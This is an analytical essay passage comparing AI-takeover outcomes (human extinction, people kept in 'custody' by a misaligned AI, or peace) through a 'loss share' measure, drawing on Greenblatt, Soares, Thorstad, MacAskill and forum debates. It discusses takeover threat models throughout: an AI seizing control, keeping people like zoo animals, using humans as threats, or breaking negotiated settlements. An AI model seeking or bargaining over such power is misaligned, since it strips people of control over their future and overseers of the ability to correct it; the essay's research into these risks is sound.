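The same writers seem to agree much more about the value of the future. In his reply to Greenblatt's notes, Soares welcomed what he took to be their shared conclusion, that a rogue superintelligence would ruin the future permanently and at best "relegate humanity to something like zoo animals". Two years earlier, he had similarly told Christiano that people might get a small future on an asteroid turned into a computer, in an alien zoo, or even around a star of their own. He hadn't thought much about which, because it mattered so little compared with the rest of the universe.

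Buck Shlegeris, who works with Greenblatt and also takes the possibility of survival seriously, seems to agree. When he objected in one discussion to the claim that everyone would die, another participant complained that people who make this objection talk as if a small captive population were good news. The participant said that wolves of 20,000 years ago wouldn't have chosen to become dogs. Greenblatt replied that Shlegeris considers an AI takeover very bad even if the AI spares most people now alive, mainly because the vast majority of resources would be lost.

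Yudkowsky and Soares make the same judgment in a footnote in the material for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call it a "cosmic-scale tragedy" for humanity to lose all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe, and describe the survivors' home as a terrarium. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare building superintelligence to drinking poison, and argue that a slim chance of a brilliant doctor saving you, but leaving you paralysed from the neck down, is hardly a reason to drink it.

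The loss share helps explain why people who disagree widely about survival can nearly agree about the loss. Suppose every takeover that doesn't cause extinction leaves ten billion people living well on Earth for a billion years. On the Earth-only baseline, Greenblatt's 25 percent chance of extinction gives a takeover an expected loss share of about 0.25, while a 99 percent chance gives 0.99. Deaths in a surviving population barely change these figures, because the population can grow back. On the cosmic baseline, both expected loss shares are within one part in ten trillion of 1.

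So somebody who expects humanity to settle the stars can change their mind completely about whether people would survive a takeover and hardly change their estimate of the loss. Greenblatt says that moderate disagreements about the death toll shouldn't change what people do very much. But these writers agree about survival under AI control partly because most of them already value the enormous future that a takeover would prevent.

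One commenter on Soares's post didn't think the public shares this view. The commenter said most people care much more about whether somebody will kill them and their families than about who controls distant galaxies, so telling them that death is almost certain, if it isn't, could frighten them into supporting a cause they would otherwise care about less. Soares replied that people do say this when asked, but would probably realise on reflection that they were mistaken.

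The surveys partly support each of them, since most of the public chose the step with more deaths, but fewer did after a reminder about the long-term future. Soares is still guessing about what people would conclude on reflection. The forecasts also matter much more to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because for that person the difference between a 5 percent death toll and a 95 percent one is almost all that matters.

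A more fundamental disagreement is whether the stars would go to waste. According to *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, AIs that killed or disempowered humanity could still build an intergalactic civilisation of their own, so losing human control doesn't have to mean losing all future value. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* contrasts this with an asteroid impact that kills everyone and leaves no complex life to spread through the universe. MacAskill also expects the AI to go to the stars in practically every case of disempowerment. He concludes that AI safety is about who should guide the future rather than whether there will be one.

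This is a serious objection on the total view, because good lives for AI minds could make up for most or all of the human loss. But an AI civilisation could be very large and active without containing any such lives.

### A billionth of the stars

By a billionth of resources, these writers sometimes mean what the AI gives up and sometimes what people get, and the two can be very different. In the settled supercluster, with its 10¹³ stars and ten billion people around each, a month's delay out of a billion years loses the AI about as much as going without 800 of those stars for the whole period. If people then get only the Earth, with its ten billion inhabitants, they receive one star's worth of population, and the rest is lost in the delay.

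An AI whose goals needed only a tenth of the stars could leave the rest to people without giving up anything it wanted. Yudkowsky doubts that such an AI is likely, because an AI with many different goals could probably use a little more energy for at least one of them.

On the total view, what matters for the human part of the future is how much people receive and how well they use it. If they hold a fraction *s* of what they would have used under peace, and use it equally well, they keep a fraction *s* of the value, so:

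loss share = 1 − *s*

Here are some possible shares of the supercluster over a billion years, if the AI's own minds add no welfare:

| Share that people hold | Stars | Future human lives | Loss share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth alone | 1 | 10¹⁷ | 0.9999999999999 |
| A billionth | 10,000 | 10²¹ | 0.999999999 |
| A millionth | 10 million | 10²⁴ | 0.999999 |
| A thousandth | 10 billion | 10²⁷ | 0.999 |
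| A tenth | 10¹² | 10²⁹ | 0.9 |
| Half | 5 × 10¹² | 5 × 10²⁹ | 0.5 |

A billionth of the supercluster would be a wonderful gift by any ordinary standard, even though its loss share would be 0.999999999. People could live around 10,000 stars, and there would be 10,000 times as many future lives as the Earth alone could hold. That is ten billion times the number of people who have ever lived, which is about 10¹¹.

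The loss share measures only the fraction of the future that is missing, so it doesn't show how large the AI's gift is when 10²¹ lives are a billionth of 10³⁰. Anyone choosing between an AI that gives people the Earth and one that gives them 10,000 stars should compare the numbers of lives, because the difference is enormous even though the two loss shares agree to nine decimal places.

To bring custody even to the midpoint of the scale, the AI would have to leave people half of what they would have used. That is far more than the amounts discussed in the debate about survival. Greenblatt counts a motive as large if the AI would use more than a thousandth of its resources to keep people alive. If it gave people exactly a thousandth, the loss share would still be 0.999. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that any chance of a larger share depends on what happens before the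 AIs gain an overwhelming advantage, after which people would have little to bargain with.

These figures do not depend on the size of the region. If 10²⁰ stars are within reach, a billionth of them is 10¹¹, about as many as in a galaxy, and the share lost is the same as for 10,000 stars out of 10¹³.

Custody that keeps people in misery ranks as worse than extinction on this scale. If the people around those 10,000 stars had lives as bad as ordinary lives are good, the loss share would be 1.000000001. If they filled half the supercluster, it would be 1.5. Greenblatt thinks AIs are unlikely to actively want to harm people, but he mentions that an AI might mistreat humans as a threat against somebody who cares about them. Another participant in the debate with Christiano worried that an AI with a trace of kindness might also have a trace of cruelty, and thought it might be better to die than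 to find out. Christiano replied that training gives AI systems much less reason to become spiteful than evolution gave humans.

The shares in the table also assume that people at peace would have settled the whole supercluster. If they would have settled only 20,000 stars, 10,000 stars under an AI would be half of that future, and the loss share would be 0.5. If they would never have left the Earth, the same 10,000 stars would be 10,000 times as good as peace, and the loss share would be −9,999.

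## 2020 to 2026: doubts about how much peace is worth

In the calculations so far, we have assumed that humanity at peace would last a billion years on Earth or settle the stars, and would make reasonably good use of either. Several philosophers have recently argued that this is too optimistic. Most of them were asking how much preventing extinction is worth, but anything that makes a free future less valuable also reduces what is lost when an AI takes it away.

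### A dangerous peace

Peace means that there is no catastrophe now. It is no guarantee against one in the next century, or the one after that. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, works out what follows if the danger never lets up. He begins with a model of Ord's in which every century of human existence has the same value, the risk of extinction in each century is always *r*, and nothing valuable happens after extinction. Humanity gets through one century with probability 1 − *r*, through two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The sum of these probabilities is the number of centuries it can expect:

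expected centuries = (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

When the risk per century, *r*, is small, humanity can expect to last about 1/*r* centuries. The expected number is about 1,000 centuries at a risk of one in 1,000, but only four at a risk of 20 percent.

Many people who worry about extinction believe the risk is closer to 20 percent. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If extinction were that likely in every century, humanity could expect to survive five more centuries. With ten billion people alive at a time, that would mean 5 × 10¹⁰ lives, compared with 10¹⁷ in the Earth-only baseline.

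Thorstad concludes that people who think the risk is high have less reason to reduce it than they suppose. In the model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1, because the people saved face the same danger again in the next century.

He treats every existential catastrophe as an extinction and doesn't apply the model to life under an AI, but it can easily be applied. An AI custodian could prevent wars, engineered plagues and every other human-made disaster, but do nothing about asteroids and supervolcanoes. Ord estimates the risk from natural dangers at about one in 10,000 per century, which would give people 9,999 centuries, or about a million years. If ten billion people lived as well as they would at peace, custody would be about 2,000 times as good as peace.

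| Risk of extinction per century at peace | Expected centuries at peace | Loss share of excellent custody, with a risk of one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One in 6 | 5 | −2,000 |
| One in 100 | 99 | −100 |
| One in 1,000 | 999 | −9 |
| One in 10,000 | 9,999 | 0 |
| One in 100,000 | 99,999 | 0.9 |

When peace is as dangerous as in the top row, custody doesn't have to be excellent to be worth more than peace. A population of ten million living well under the AI is then worth about twice as much as peace, so its loss share is −1, compared with 0.999 when peace was worth a billion years. If the AI instead looks after one last generation of ten billion people, the loss share falls from 0.9999999 to 0.8.

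This is about the best case for custody on the total view, but it assumes that the custodian is safe. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) describe several ways in which an AI that at first looks after people could later kill them. It might value only some of the things people need to stay alive, and stop providing the rest once technology allowed it to separate them. It might also stop working and leave people dependent on machines they no longer understand. If the chance of such a failure is one in six per century, people can expect to survive no longer under the AI than on their own.

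The comparison also leaves out where the danger at peace comes from. Growiec and Prettner report that AI accounts for about ten of the nearly 17 percentage points in Ord's estimate. If all of those AI catastrophes are takeovers that leave people in the same excellent custody, peace ends in custody 60 percent of the time and in extinction 40 percent. Peace is then worth five free centuries plus 60 percent of 9,999 centuries under the AI, or about 6,004 centuries. Custody now is only 1.7 times as good, and its loss share is −0.67 instead of −2,000. Most of the apparent advantage of an immediate takeover came from leaving out that people at peace would probably end up under an AI anyway.

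### Whether the danger passes

Few people who accept a risk like one in six for this century expect it to stay that high. Sagan thought a civilisation acquires the means to destroy itself before it learns to control them, and is fairly safe if it survives this "time of perils". In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad agrees that this pattern could make the future hugely valuable after all, if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low.

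Both conditions also matter for custody. In the following table, people at peace face a risk of one in six per century during the dangerous period and one in a million afterwards. The custodian keeps the risk at one in 10,000 throughout.

| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of surviving it | Expected centuries at peace | Loss share of excellent custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 69% | 694,000 | 0.99 |
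| 10 centuries | 16% | 162,000 | 0.94 |
| 20 centuries | 2.6% | 26,000 | 0.62 |
| 50 centuries | 0.01% | 115 | −86 |

If the danger passes within a thousand years, human survival under AI control is almost as bad as extinction, even though nobody ever leaves the Earth. If the danger lasts for 5,000 years, survival under AI control is far better than peace.

The Earth-only baseline is realistic only if the later risk is very low. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years requires a risk below about two in a million in every century. An even chance requires a risk of about one in 14 million per century.

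Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk, including Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity would grow wiser and Ord's suggestion that it might become more united. China and India each already contain more than 15 percent of the world's people, so merging all countries into one actor would multiply the number of people either has reason to protect by less than seven. For the United States, with about 4 percent, the factor would be about 25. Both factors are far smaller than the many thousands by which the risk needs to fall.

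The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a more detailed argument. As societies get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available. However, consumption causes the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, while the dangers that worry people most come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could send one towards it. The result holds for societies that spend the best possible amount on safety, which no society seems to do at present.

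Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but natural disasters make up very little of Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk. An AI that had taken control of the Earth could probably also overpower a colony on Mars. The distances between stars might protect more remote settlements, but not until many millennia from now.

These are good reasons not to be confident that the risk will fall far enough soon. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that they are weaker reasons to be nearly certain that it won't. If near-permanent safety has only a 10 percent chance of being achievable, and humanity has only a 10 percent chance of surviving long enough to achieve it, the future becomes a hundred times less valuable, which is a small reduction compared with the other numbers involved. On the Earth-only baseline, a 1 percent chance of lasting the full billion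 years is worth 100,000 centuries. That is ten times what people could expect under a custodian with a risk of one in 10,000, so custody would have a loss share of 0.9. Custody would be as good as peace only if the chance were about one in a thousand.

But we should be equally open-minded about the custodian. It might also find a way to keep people safe for a billion years, and if it has a 10 percent chance of doing so, custody is again ten times as good as peace. When population and welfare are the same in both outcomes, the comparison depends on whether people or the AI would be more likely to achieve lasting safety. An AI able to hold power permanently has presumably put an end to wars and engineered plagues, which favours custody, but people at peace might have equally capable AI systems working for them. In a note, Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous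 period, for example by putting civilisation under a single ruler that manages the risks. This is probably the most important possibility for the comparison, because it could make custody safer than peace or make peace as safe as custody.

### Fewer people

Humanity might also survive and shrink. According to Thorstad, women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and most demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then fall. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the average settled at 1.66, only another 20 to 30 billion people would ever be born. Even at 1.8, the total would be about 30 billion.

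If peace is worth 30 billion lives, a comfortable last generation of ten billion has a loss share of only 0.67. On the same assumption, a custodian that kept the population at ten billion for a million years would be more than 3,000 times as good as peace.

However, it isn't obvious why there would be more people under an AI than at peace. If people at peace have few children by choice, they would presumably have few under an AI too. The two populations would shrink together, and the loss share would be 0 if everyone lived equally well. An AI could keep the population up by pressing people to have children, but many would hate this, and it might make their lives worse.

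Such a projection is also a weak guide to what happens over thousands of years. Thorstad considers whether groups with large families could eventually reverse the decline. He replies that birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too, and children don't reliably copy their parents' family size. His reply is reasonable for the next few centuries, but over a million years even a small chance of a lasting recovery would contribute most of the expected lives. Thorstad also accepts that digital minds might behave differently, since somebody could program them to expand.

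### Staying on Earth

Perhaps people would survive indefinitely but never settle other stars. Let *P* be the probability that they reach the 10²³ people of the cosmic baseline, and assume that otherwise ten billion people at a time stay on Earth for the same billion years. The expected population at peace is then about 10¹⁰ × (1 + *P* × 10¹³), and excellent custody on Earth has this loss share:

loss share = (*P* × 10¹³) ÷ (1 + *P* × 10¹³)

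As before, custody reaches the midpoint between peace and extinction only when *P* is as low as one in ten trillion. Even when *P* is one in a million, the loss share is 1 − 10⁻⁷. It falls to 0.01 only when *P* is about one in a thousand trillion.

Even if settlement has only a 1 percent chance, dividing the expected losses by the expected value of peace gives a loss share of 1 − 10⁻¹¹, because the unlikely large future contains nearly all the expected lives. This may seem absurd, since people would probably have stayed on Earth, in which case excellent custody loses nothing. Calculating the loss share for each possible future and then averaging would give only 0.01, but that average ignores how many people live in each future. The total view combined with expected value requires the first calculation because it counts lives, so a future with ten trillion times as many people counts for ten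 trillion times as much.

If people settle space quickly, the danger of peace does not by itself lower *P* enough. Assuming the Solar System is already full and the risk is 20 percent per century, Thorstad still calculates 4 × 10¹⁹ expected lives. That is 400,000 times as many lives as there would be if ten billion people at a time lived under an AI for a million years. He calls this calculation generous because it spreads the population evenly over time, when the large populations would come much later.

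The value of peace can depend on how long it takes to settle the stars. Suppose that the risk stays at one in six per century until people have settled enough stars to be safe, and then disappears. If this takes 10,000 years, humanity has about one chance in 80 million of getting there, but with 10³⁰ lives at stake, custody is still much closer in value to extinction than to peace. If it takes 20,000 years, the chance is about one in seven quadrillion, and peace is worth roughly as much as the million years in custody. If it takes a few thousand years longer than that, custody is clearly better than peace.

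### Small chances of enormous futures

Many people will feel that something has gone wrong when one chance in 80 million settles the question. Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for giving small probabilities of astronomical gains too much weight in decisions. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) quotes a well-known example from Bostrom. He gave his estimate of 10⁵² future lives a 1 percent chance of being correct, and concluded that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (On these inputs it should be ten billion times more than that, which perhaps shows how little grip anyone has on such numbers.)

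Thorstad describes a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that shows how easily unlikely futures can dominate expected value. In the model, people begin settling the stars in a thousand years and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light until they go extinct. Tarsney compares spending a million dollars to make extinction in the next thousand years slightly less likely with spending it on a certain gain of 10,000 years of healthy life for people today. Reducing the risk has the higher expected value if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3 percent per century. Thorstad then slows the settlers to five light years every thousand years, because they would have little reason to leave a new planet until it filled up, and the threshold falls to about 0.145 percent.

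In this model the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so while people are spreading through the galaxy the value of the future is roughly proportional to 1/*r*⁴, where *r* is the risk per century. A risk ten times lower makes the future about 10,000 times as valuable. Suppose someone is 99.9 percent sure that the risk is 1 percent per century and thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that it is a tenth of that. About 91 percent of the expected value they assign to the future comes from the lower risk. Most of the value this person thinks humanity would lose under custody is therefore in futures they don't expect to happen.

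One response is to ignore any probability below some limit, such as one in a million. If *P* is one in ten million, this moves excellent custody from 0.999999 to 0. But it is hard to say why the limit should be there, or why custody should jump from one end of the scale to the other when *P* crosses it. The answer can also depend on whether we count possibilities separately or together. If five separate routes to the stars each have one chance in two million of succeeding, each falls below the limit, but their combined probability is above it.

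Setting no limit also causes problems. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that if there is any chance at all of creating infinitely many happy minds, the expected value of the future is infinite. A commenter replied that it would then be infinite whatever we did. People under an AI also have some tiny chance of escaping and reaching the same infinite future, so the loss share would be one infinite quantity divided by another, which has no definite value. Anyone who uses expected value to place custody next to extinction therefore has to stop following it before the values become infinite.

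The objection to tiny probabilities is a good one, but it gives little reason to rank custody far above extinction unless the chance of settlement really is tiny. A person who thinks people will probably never leave the Earth might still give settlement a 1 or 5 percent chance. We take chances of that size seriously in ordinary life, and on the total view they are more than enough to make custody nearly as bad as extinction.

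### Futures that waste the stars

Even if people settle the stars, they may use them badly. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argues that a free humanity should expect to fall far short of the best it could achieve. The series approximates the value of the future by multiplying Surviving, the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, by Flourishing, the expected value of the future if it does.

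MacAskill assumes, as an example, an 80 percent chance of Surviving and, given Survival, a future 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk of not Surviving would add 20 percent of 10 percent, or 2 percent of the best feasible future. Raising Flourishing to its maximum would add 80 percent of the missing 90 percent, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much. He says these numbers are close to his own views.

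MacAskill and Moorhouse think a near-best future, meaning one at least 90 percent as good as the best feasible one, is a small target that people could easily miss. People could avoid every obvious catastrophe and still end up with mistaken values, or not care enough about doing what is best. Many people asked to imagine utopia would describe something like our society without its worst problems and with plenty of the things we want now. MacAskill thinks the step from today's world to that utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best futures.

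A kind AI could give people on Earth this common-sense utopia. Under MacAskill's definitions, that outcome would probably still count as a failure of Surviving, even though everyone survived. He groups misaligned AI takeover with extinction among futures of roughly zero value, and lists both permanent disempowerment and extinction as catastrophes that must be avoided for Surviving. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from Forethought, the research group that published the series, gives the example of an AI that takes power and conserves *Homo sapiens* as we have conserved giant pandas. That takeover would also be an existential catastrophe if the resulting future had almost no value.

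One might expect pessimism about Flourishing to bring custody closer to peace, since people would then have less to lose. It does, but by almost nothing. Let the best feasible future be 10³⁰ lives as good as the ones people would have in custody on Earth. (The best lives might well be better than that, which would make custody look worse.)

| Part of the best future that people achieve at peace | Loss share of excellent custody on Earth |
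|---|---|
| All of it | 1 − 10⁻¹³ |
| 10 percent | 1 − 10⁻¹² |
| 3 percent | 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1 percent | 1 − 10⁻¹¹ |

*The case for trying to make good futures better* uses a simple model in which humanity, if it avoids extinction, has a 10 percent chance of a near-best future and otherwise gets a future only 1 percent as good. Even compared with just the disappointing futures, custody is next to extinction, because people would have to waste all but one part in five trillion for custody to reach the midpoint between peace and extinction.

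Waste matters much more when people and the AI have similar resources. If nobody leaves the Earth, and people at peace achieve 3 percent of what is possible there while an unusually wise AI custodian achieves 30 percent, custody is ten times as good as peace. Waste also matters much more if the AI settles the stars itself. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that a near-best future might come from AI systems that had worked out the right moral view and acted on it. Even if the AI's own civilisation achieved only 1 percent of the best future, the loss share of the takeover would fall from 0.9 if people would have achieved 10 percent to 0.67 if they would have achieved 3 percent. Doubting that humanity would use the stars well is therefore a reason to worry less about AI rule if AI minds can have good lives, but only a weak reason if people on Earth are the only ones who count.

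A free future could also do more harm than good. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that suffering should count about four to ten times as much as happiness, though he thinks suffering will be less common than missed opportunities for good. Suppose a future contains nine units of happiness for every unit of suffering. At a weight of four, it is worth 9 − 4 = 5. At a weight of ten, it is worth 9 − 10 = −1, and extinction would be better than peace. In that case the loss share no longer makes sense, and custody on Earth might be better than a free future simply because it would keep human suffering from spreading to other stars.

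### Survivors counted as nothing

Valuing survivors at roughly zero is reasonable if humanity's chance to settle the stars is at stake. Growiec and Prettner do much the same in a model that leaves out space settlement, where this valuation is much harder to defend.

Growiec and Prettner divide the future after powerful AI arrives by whether the AI takes over and, if it does, whether its goals fit long-run human flourishing. Goals that fit at first may also go wrong later. They define "AI doom" as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and mention in a note that people might end up like zoo animals. But their welfare calculation treats a misaligned takeover as extinction, with a value of zero, so it leaves out people who survive under a misaligned AI.

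Their best outcome is a takeover that people survive. They assume that people can't reverse a takeover or interfere after it. If the AI's goals are right and stay right, the economy might grow by 30 percent a year instead of 1.75 percent, because slow human decisions would no longer hold it back. They call this "cornucopia" and always rank it above a future without a takeover. It fits the definition of custodial survival, with a loss share below 0.

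How far the loss share falls below zero depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If welfare also counts for 3 percent less with each year of delay, people should accept up to a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction for cornucopia, which implies a loss share of about −0.83. With the stronger risk aversion that Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, welfare has an upper limit and people are already close to it. They should then accept a risk of only about one in 100,000, and the ideal takeover is almost exactly as good as no takeover.

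The same formulas can supply the missing survivors. Suppose that a misaligned AI lets everyone go on consuming as much as they did on the day it took over, for ever, but with no further growth. At the same discount rate, the loss share is about 0.05 with logarithmic utility and less than 0.00001 with stronger risk aversion. (These results use the starting consumption that the published tables imply, about 47,000 times the level at which utility is zero. If it were only 50 times that level, the figures would be 0.13 and 0.007.)

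In this model, comfortable survival under a misaligned AI is almost as good as peace. The main reasons are that the model measures welfare by each person's consumption, gives liberty no value of its own, and counts a year of life a century from now for only about 5 percent as much as one today. This discounting means that a billion years on Earth and any chance of reaching the stars, which would otherwise matter enormously, hardly count, and neither does most of what MacAskill thinks people would lose.

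## 2024 to 2026: what the placement implies for choices

Governments and AI companies can only change how likely each outcome is. Some measures would make an AI takeover less likely, while others would only make people more likely to survive one. The loss share puts a value on both kinds of change.

Suppose an action turns a 1 percent chance of extinction into a 1 percent chance of custody. The gain is 0.01 times the difference between the two loss shares. On the Earth-only baseline, with ten billion people living as well as they would at peace, the difference is 1 and the gain is 0.01. On the cosmic baseline, the difference is 10⁻¹³ and the gain is 10⁻¹⁵.

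| Shift of one percentage point | Gain, Earth-only baseline | Gain, cosmic baseline |
|---|---|---|
| From extinction to excellent custody | 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| From excellent custody to peace | 0 | 0.01 |
| From extinction to peace | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Shifting one part in a thousand trillion of probability from extinction to peace would also be worth 10⁻¹⁵. Nobody could detect such a small change in probability. So on the cosmic baseline, a plan to help people survive a takeover is worth pursuing mainly for any side effects it has on the chance of peace.

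Moving one percentage point from extinction to custody adds 10¹⁵ lives on both baselines, but moving it from custody to peace adds 10²⁸ lives on the cosmic baseline.

### Changing an estimate and changing the odds

Greenblatt writes in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that it probably shouldn't change your actions much if you come to think a takeover has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction instead of 90. This is clearly right on the cosmic baseline, where preventing one percentage point of takeover risk is worth 0.01 on either estimate. On the Earth-only baseline, if survivors live in excellent custody, it is worth 0.009 on the 90 percent estimate and 0.001 on the 10 percent estimate, a ninefold drop that could easily lead a donor to choose another cause.

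His remark is about changing an estimate, though, which is different from changing the real odds. If a takeover were going to happen and someone lowered the chance that it killed everyone from 90 percent to 10 percent, that would save, in expectation, eight billion people out of ten billion.

How to divide effort between the two aims depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the chance of takeover is 20 percent and, as Greenblatt guesses, the chance that a takeover causes extinction is 25 percent. On the Earth-only baseline, lowering the chance of takeover by one percentage point is worth 0.0025, and lowering the chance that a takeover causes extinction by one point is worth 0.002, so it makes sense to work on whichever is easier. On the cosmic baseline, the same reductions are worth 0.01 and 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ respectively.

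### Voting on extinction

The EA Forum debate of March 2025, on whether to prevent extinction or improve the futures in which "we" survive, ran into trouble over who "we" are. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, defined the word in a footnote as Earth-originating intelligent life, so as to include digital minds. By that definition custody counts as survival, and so does a takeover that kills every human being, provided the AI carries on. (An AI civilisation might hold great value of its own, which is why the footnote was there.)

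Two voters in *Discussion Thread* were both worried about AI takeover but voted on opposite sides. Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted the definition and concluded that work on AI risk is almost entirely about improving futures in which "we" survive, even if all the humans die, and he wanted it to get the most attention. The other voter complained that the footnote completely changed the meaning of the question, ignored the footnote, and voted fairly strongly for preventing extinction.

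The definition also affected people's probability estimates. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion, Moorhouse put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1 percent, because he could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AIs. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, put it at about 90 percent without one. He expected an AI to wipe out the biosphere and didn't think the AI would count as life that matters morally. Tremlett, the host, then suggested counting a world of unconscious AIs and no people as extinction. One participant disliked building a moral judgment into the question and asked what would happen if some small component of the AI had a little moral value.

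Custody counts as survival on all these definitions, since people are still alive. Several voters thought this might not be much comfort. One called survival a very low bar, because it could include permanent disempowerment or extreme suffering. Another compared making AI safe to an exam, in which a pass means people aren't killed and an A means they flourish. This voter suspected that a bare pass might not be worth much, guessed that 1 to 5 percent of current effort goes into the questions that separate an A from a pass, and suggested 5 to 20 percent.

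One participant proposed a better division, which would group ensuring that there is a future at all with keeping people in control of it, and separate both from improving whatever future we get, whether people or AIs run it. This suits the cosmic baseline, where preventing a takeover belongs with preventing extinction. On the Earth-only baseline, making an AI's rule kinder could be worth as much as preventing that rule.

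A forum user called jackva doubted that the debate was worth having, because few projects predictably serve only one of the two aims and because arguing in public about trading extinction against other losses puts people off. The first point applies to much technical work on AI. A method that stops AI systems from seizing power reduces the risk of both extinction and custody, so people can support it without ranking the two. The ranking matters for measures that help only after control is lost, such as shelters or offers to the AI.

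### Bargaining for a share

People might also reach custody by agreement. Some advocates of building AI quickly argue that even an AI whose goals conflict with ours would probably negotiate rather than fight, because wars usually leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. People could then accept a very small share of everything and still be rich.

A self-interested AI wouldn't give up more in an agreement than it would lose by wiping people out. That loss includes whatever people could credibly threaten to destroy, but it might still be small, since an engineered plague could take few resources. Keeping everybody alive would take more, at least at first. Ten billion people living as densely as people do in Bangladesh would take up about 5 percent of the world's land, and farming now uses about a third of it. A 0.01 percent share of resources would be plenty once the AI had settled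 other stars, but people couldn't live on 0.01 percent of the Earth before then.

The AI might also break the agreement. It would have less to lose by doing this as it grew stronger, so people would need some lasting way to punish it, perhaps a device that automatically destroyed things it wanted.

Suppose the agreement holds anyway, and gives people 0.01 percent of the settled supercluster. They would have a billion stars and 10²⁶ future lives, with a loss share of 0.9999. They should accept this if they had already lost control, but the prospect of such an agreement is a much weaker reason to build the AI sooner. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that talks fail and everyone dies, the expected loss share is still about 0.9999, and even a one in a thousand chance of peace would be worth ten times as much as the gamble of building the AI. On the Earth-only baseline, with a settlement as good as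 peace, the gamble has an expected loss share of only 0.05, and somebody might think that faster medical progress made up for it.

Larger shares would change this. An agreement that secured a tenth of the stars would have a loss share of 0.9, so exchanging a 1 percent chance of extinction for a 1 percent chance of that agreement is worth 0.001, a tenth as much as exchanging it for peace. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* criticises the contrary assumption that futures are either very good or roughly as bad as extinction, with little in between. On that assumption, moving from extinction to any kind of custody would achieve almost nothing.

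### What to tell the public

The placement also affects how to warn people honestly. Duleba (2024) announced in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that Soares's institute would try to persuade governments to shut down development of the most advanced AI. Its central message was that misaligned AI smarter than humans "will kill everyone, including their children".

Greenblatt objected in the comments that a takeover would probably leave somebody alive, and suggested saying that AI would kill a high fraction of humanity. Duleba replied that the more exotic kinds of survival, such as aliens buying scans of human brains, wouldn't reassure audiences. Kaj Sotala agreed that most reasonable people would consider being kept as a brain scan, open to any cruelty, equivalent to death or worse. Oliver Habryka thought the difference mattered a good deal if people would get a solar system or two and decent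 lives.

Another participant in the discussion of MIRI's plan pointed out that the two sides were picturing different scenarios. In one, everybody dies and some brain scans sit on a hard drive. In the other, some people may die in a violent coup, but the rest continue to live normal lives on Earth under some AI surveillance. The participant accepted that these might be much the same for the long-term future, but expected the average person to find the first far more alarming, and "not necessarily for bad reasons".

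This is the strongest point against treating custody and extinction as interchangeable in public. It moves even people who accept the arithmetic. One commenter thought that keeping only one part in 10²³ of our resources was extremely close to losing everything. Another noticed that "all the stars explode" and "earth explodes" felt very different, and wasn't confident enough about morality to dismiss the feeling. A MIRI employee was horrified by the thought of family and friends all dying soon, but believed on reflection that wasting the stars would be the greater loss. If MIRI came to expect a takeover that spared people, this employee wanted it to change its message, even if the new one was less punchy. That seems right, because a parent who supports a ban to save her children's lives deserves to know if they would probably live.

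For some people, better odds of survival would even weaken the case for a ban. Barnett, a critic of MIRI in the same discussion, opposed a pause largely because he cares about people now alive, most of whom he expects to die in a much poorer world without advanced AI. He also doubted that a pause would make AI much safer. Suppose, in his favor, that AI would end death from old age unless it killed everyone, and that waiting 30 years would cut the chance of takeover from 20 percent to 10. With ten billion people and lives of 100 years, three billion would die during the wait.

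If every takeover causes extinction, hurrying kills two billion of those people in expectation and waiting leads to the deaths of 3.7 billion. If every takeover ends in comfortable custody with the same medicine, hurrying kills none of them and waiting leads to the deaths of three billion, so the case for hurrying is stronger. On the total view with the cosmic baseline, waiting is better in both cases, because it lowers the expected loss share by 0.1 and the 30-year delay adds back only 0.00000003.

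### Eight billion people in the rounding error

On the cosmic baseline, killing the roughly eight billion people now alive adds less than 10⁻²⁰ to the loss share of a takeover. Many readers will think this refutes the total view, because a theory on which murdering everybody is barely worse than looking after them seems unfit for ranking catastrophes.

A defender can reply that a larger future makes the lives of people alive today a smaller fraction of what is at stake, but doesn't make those lives matter less. The reason to prefer a takeover that spares everyone is still eight billion times as strong as the reason to save one person.

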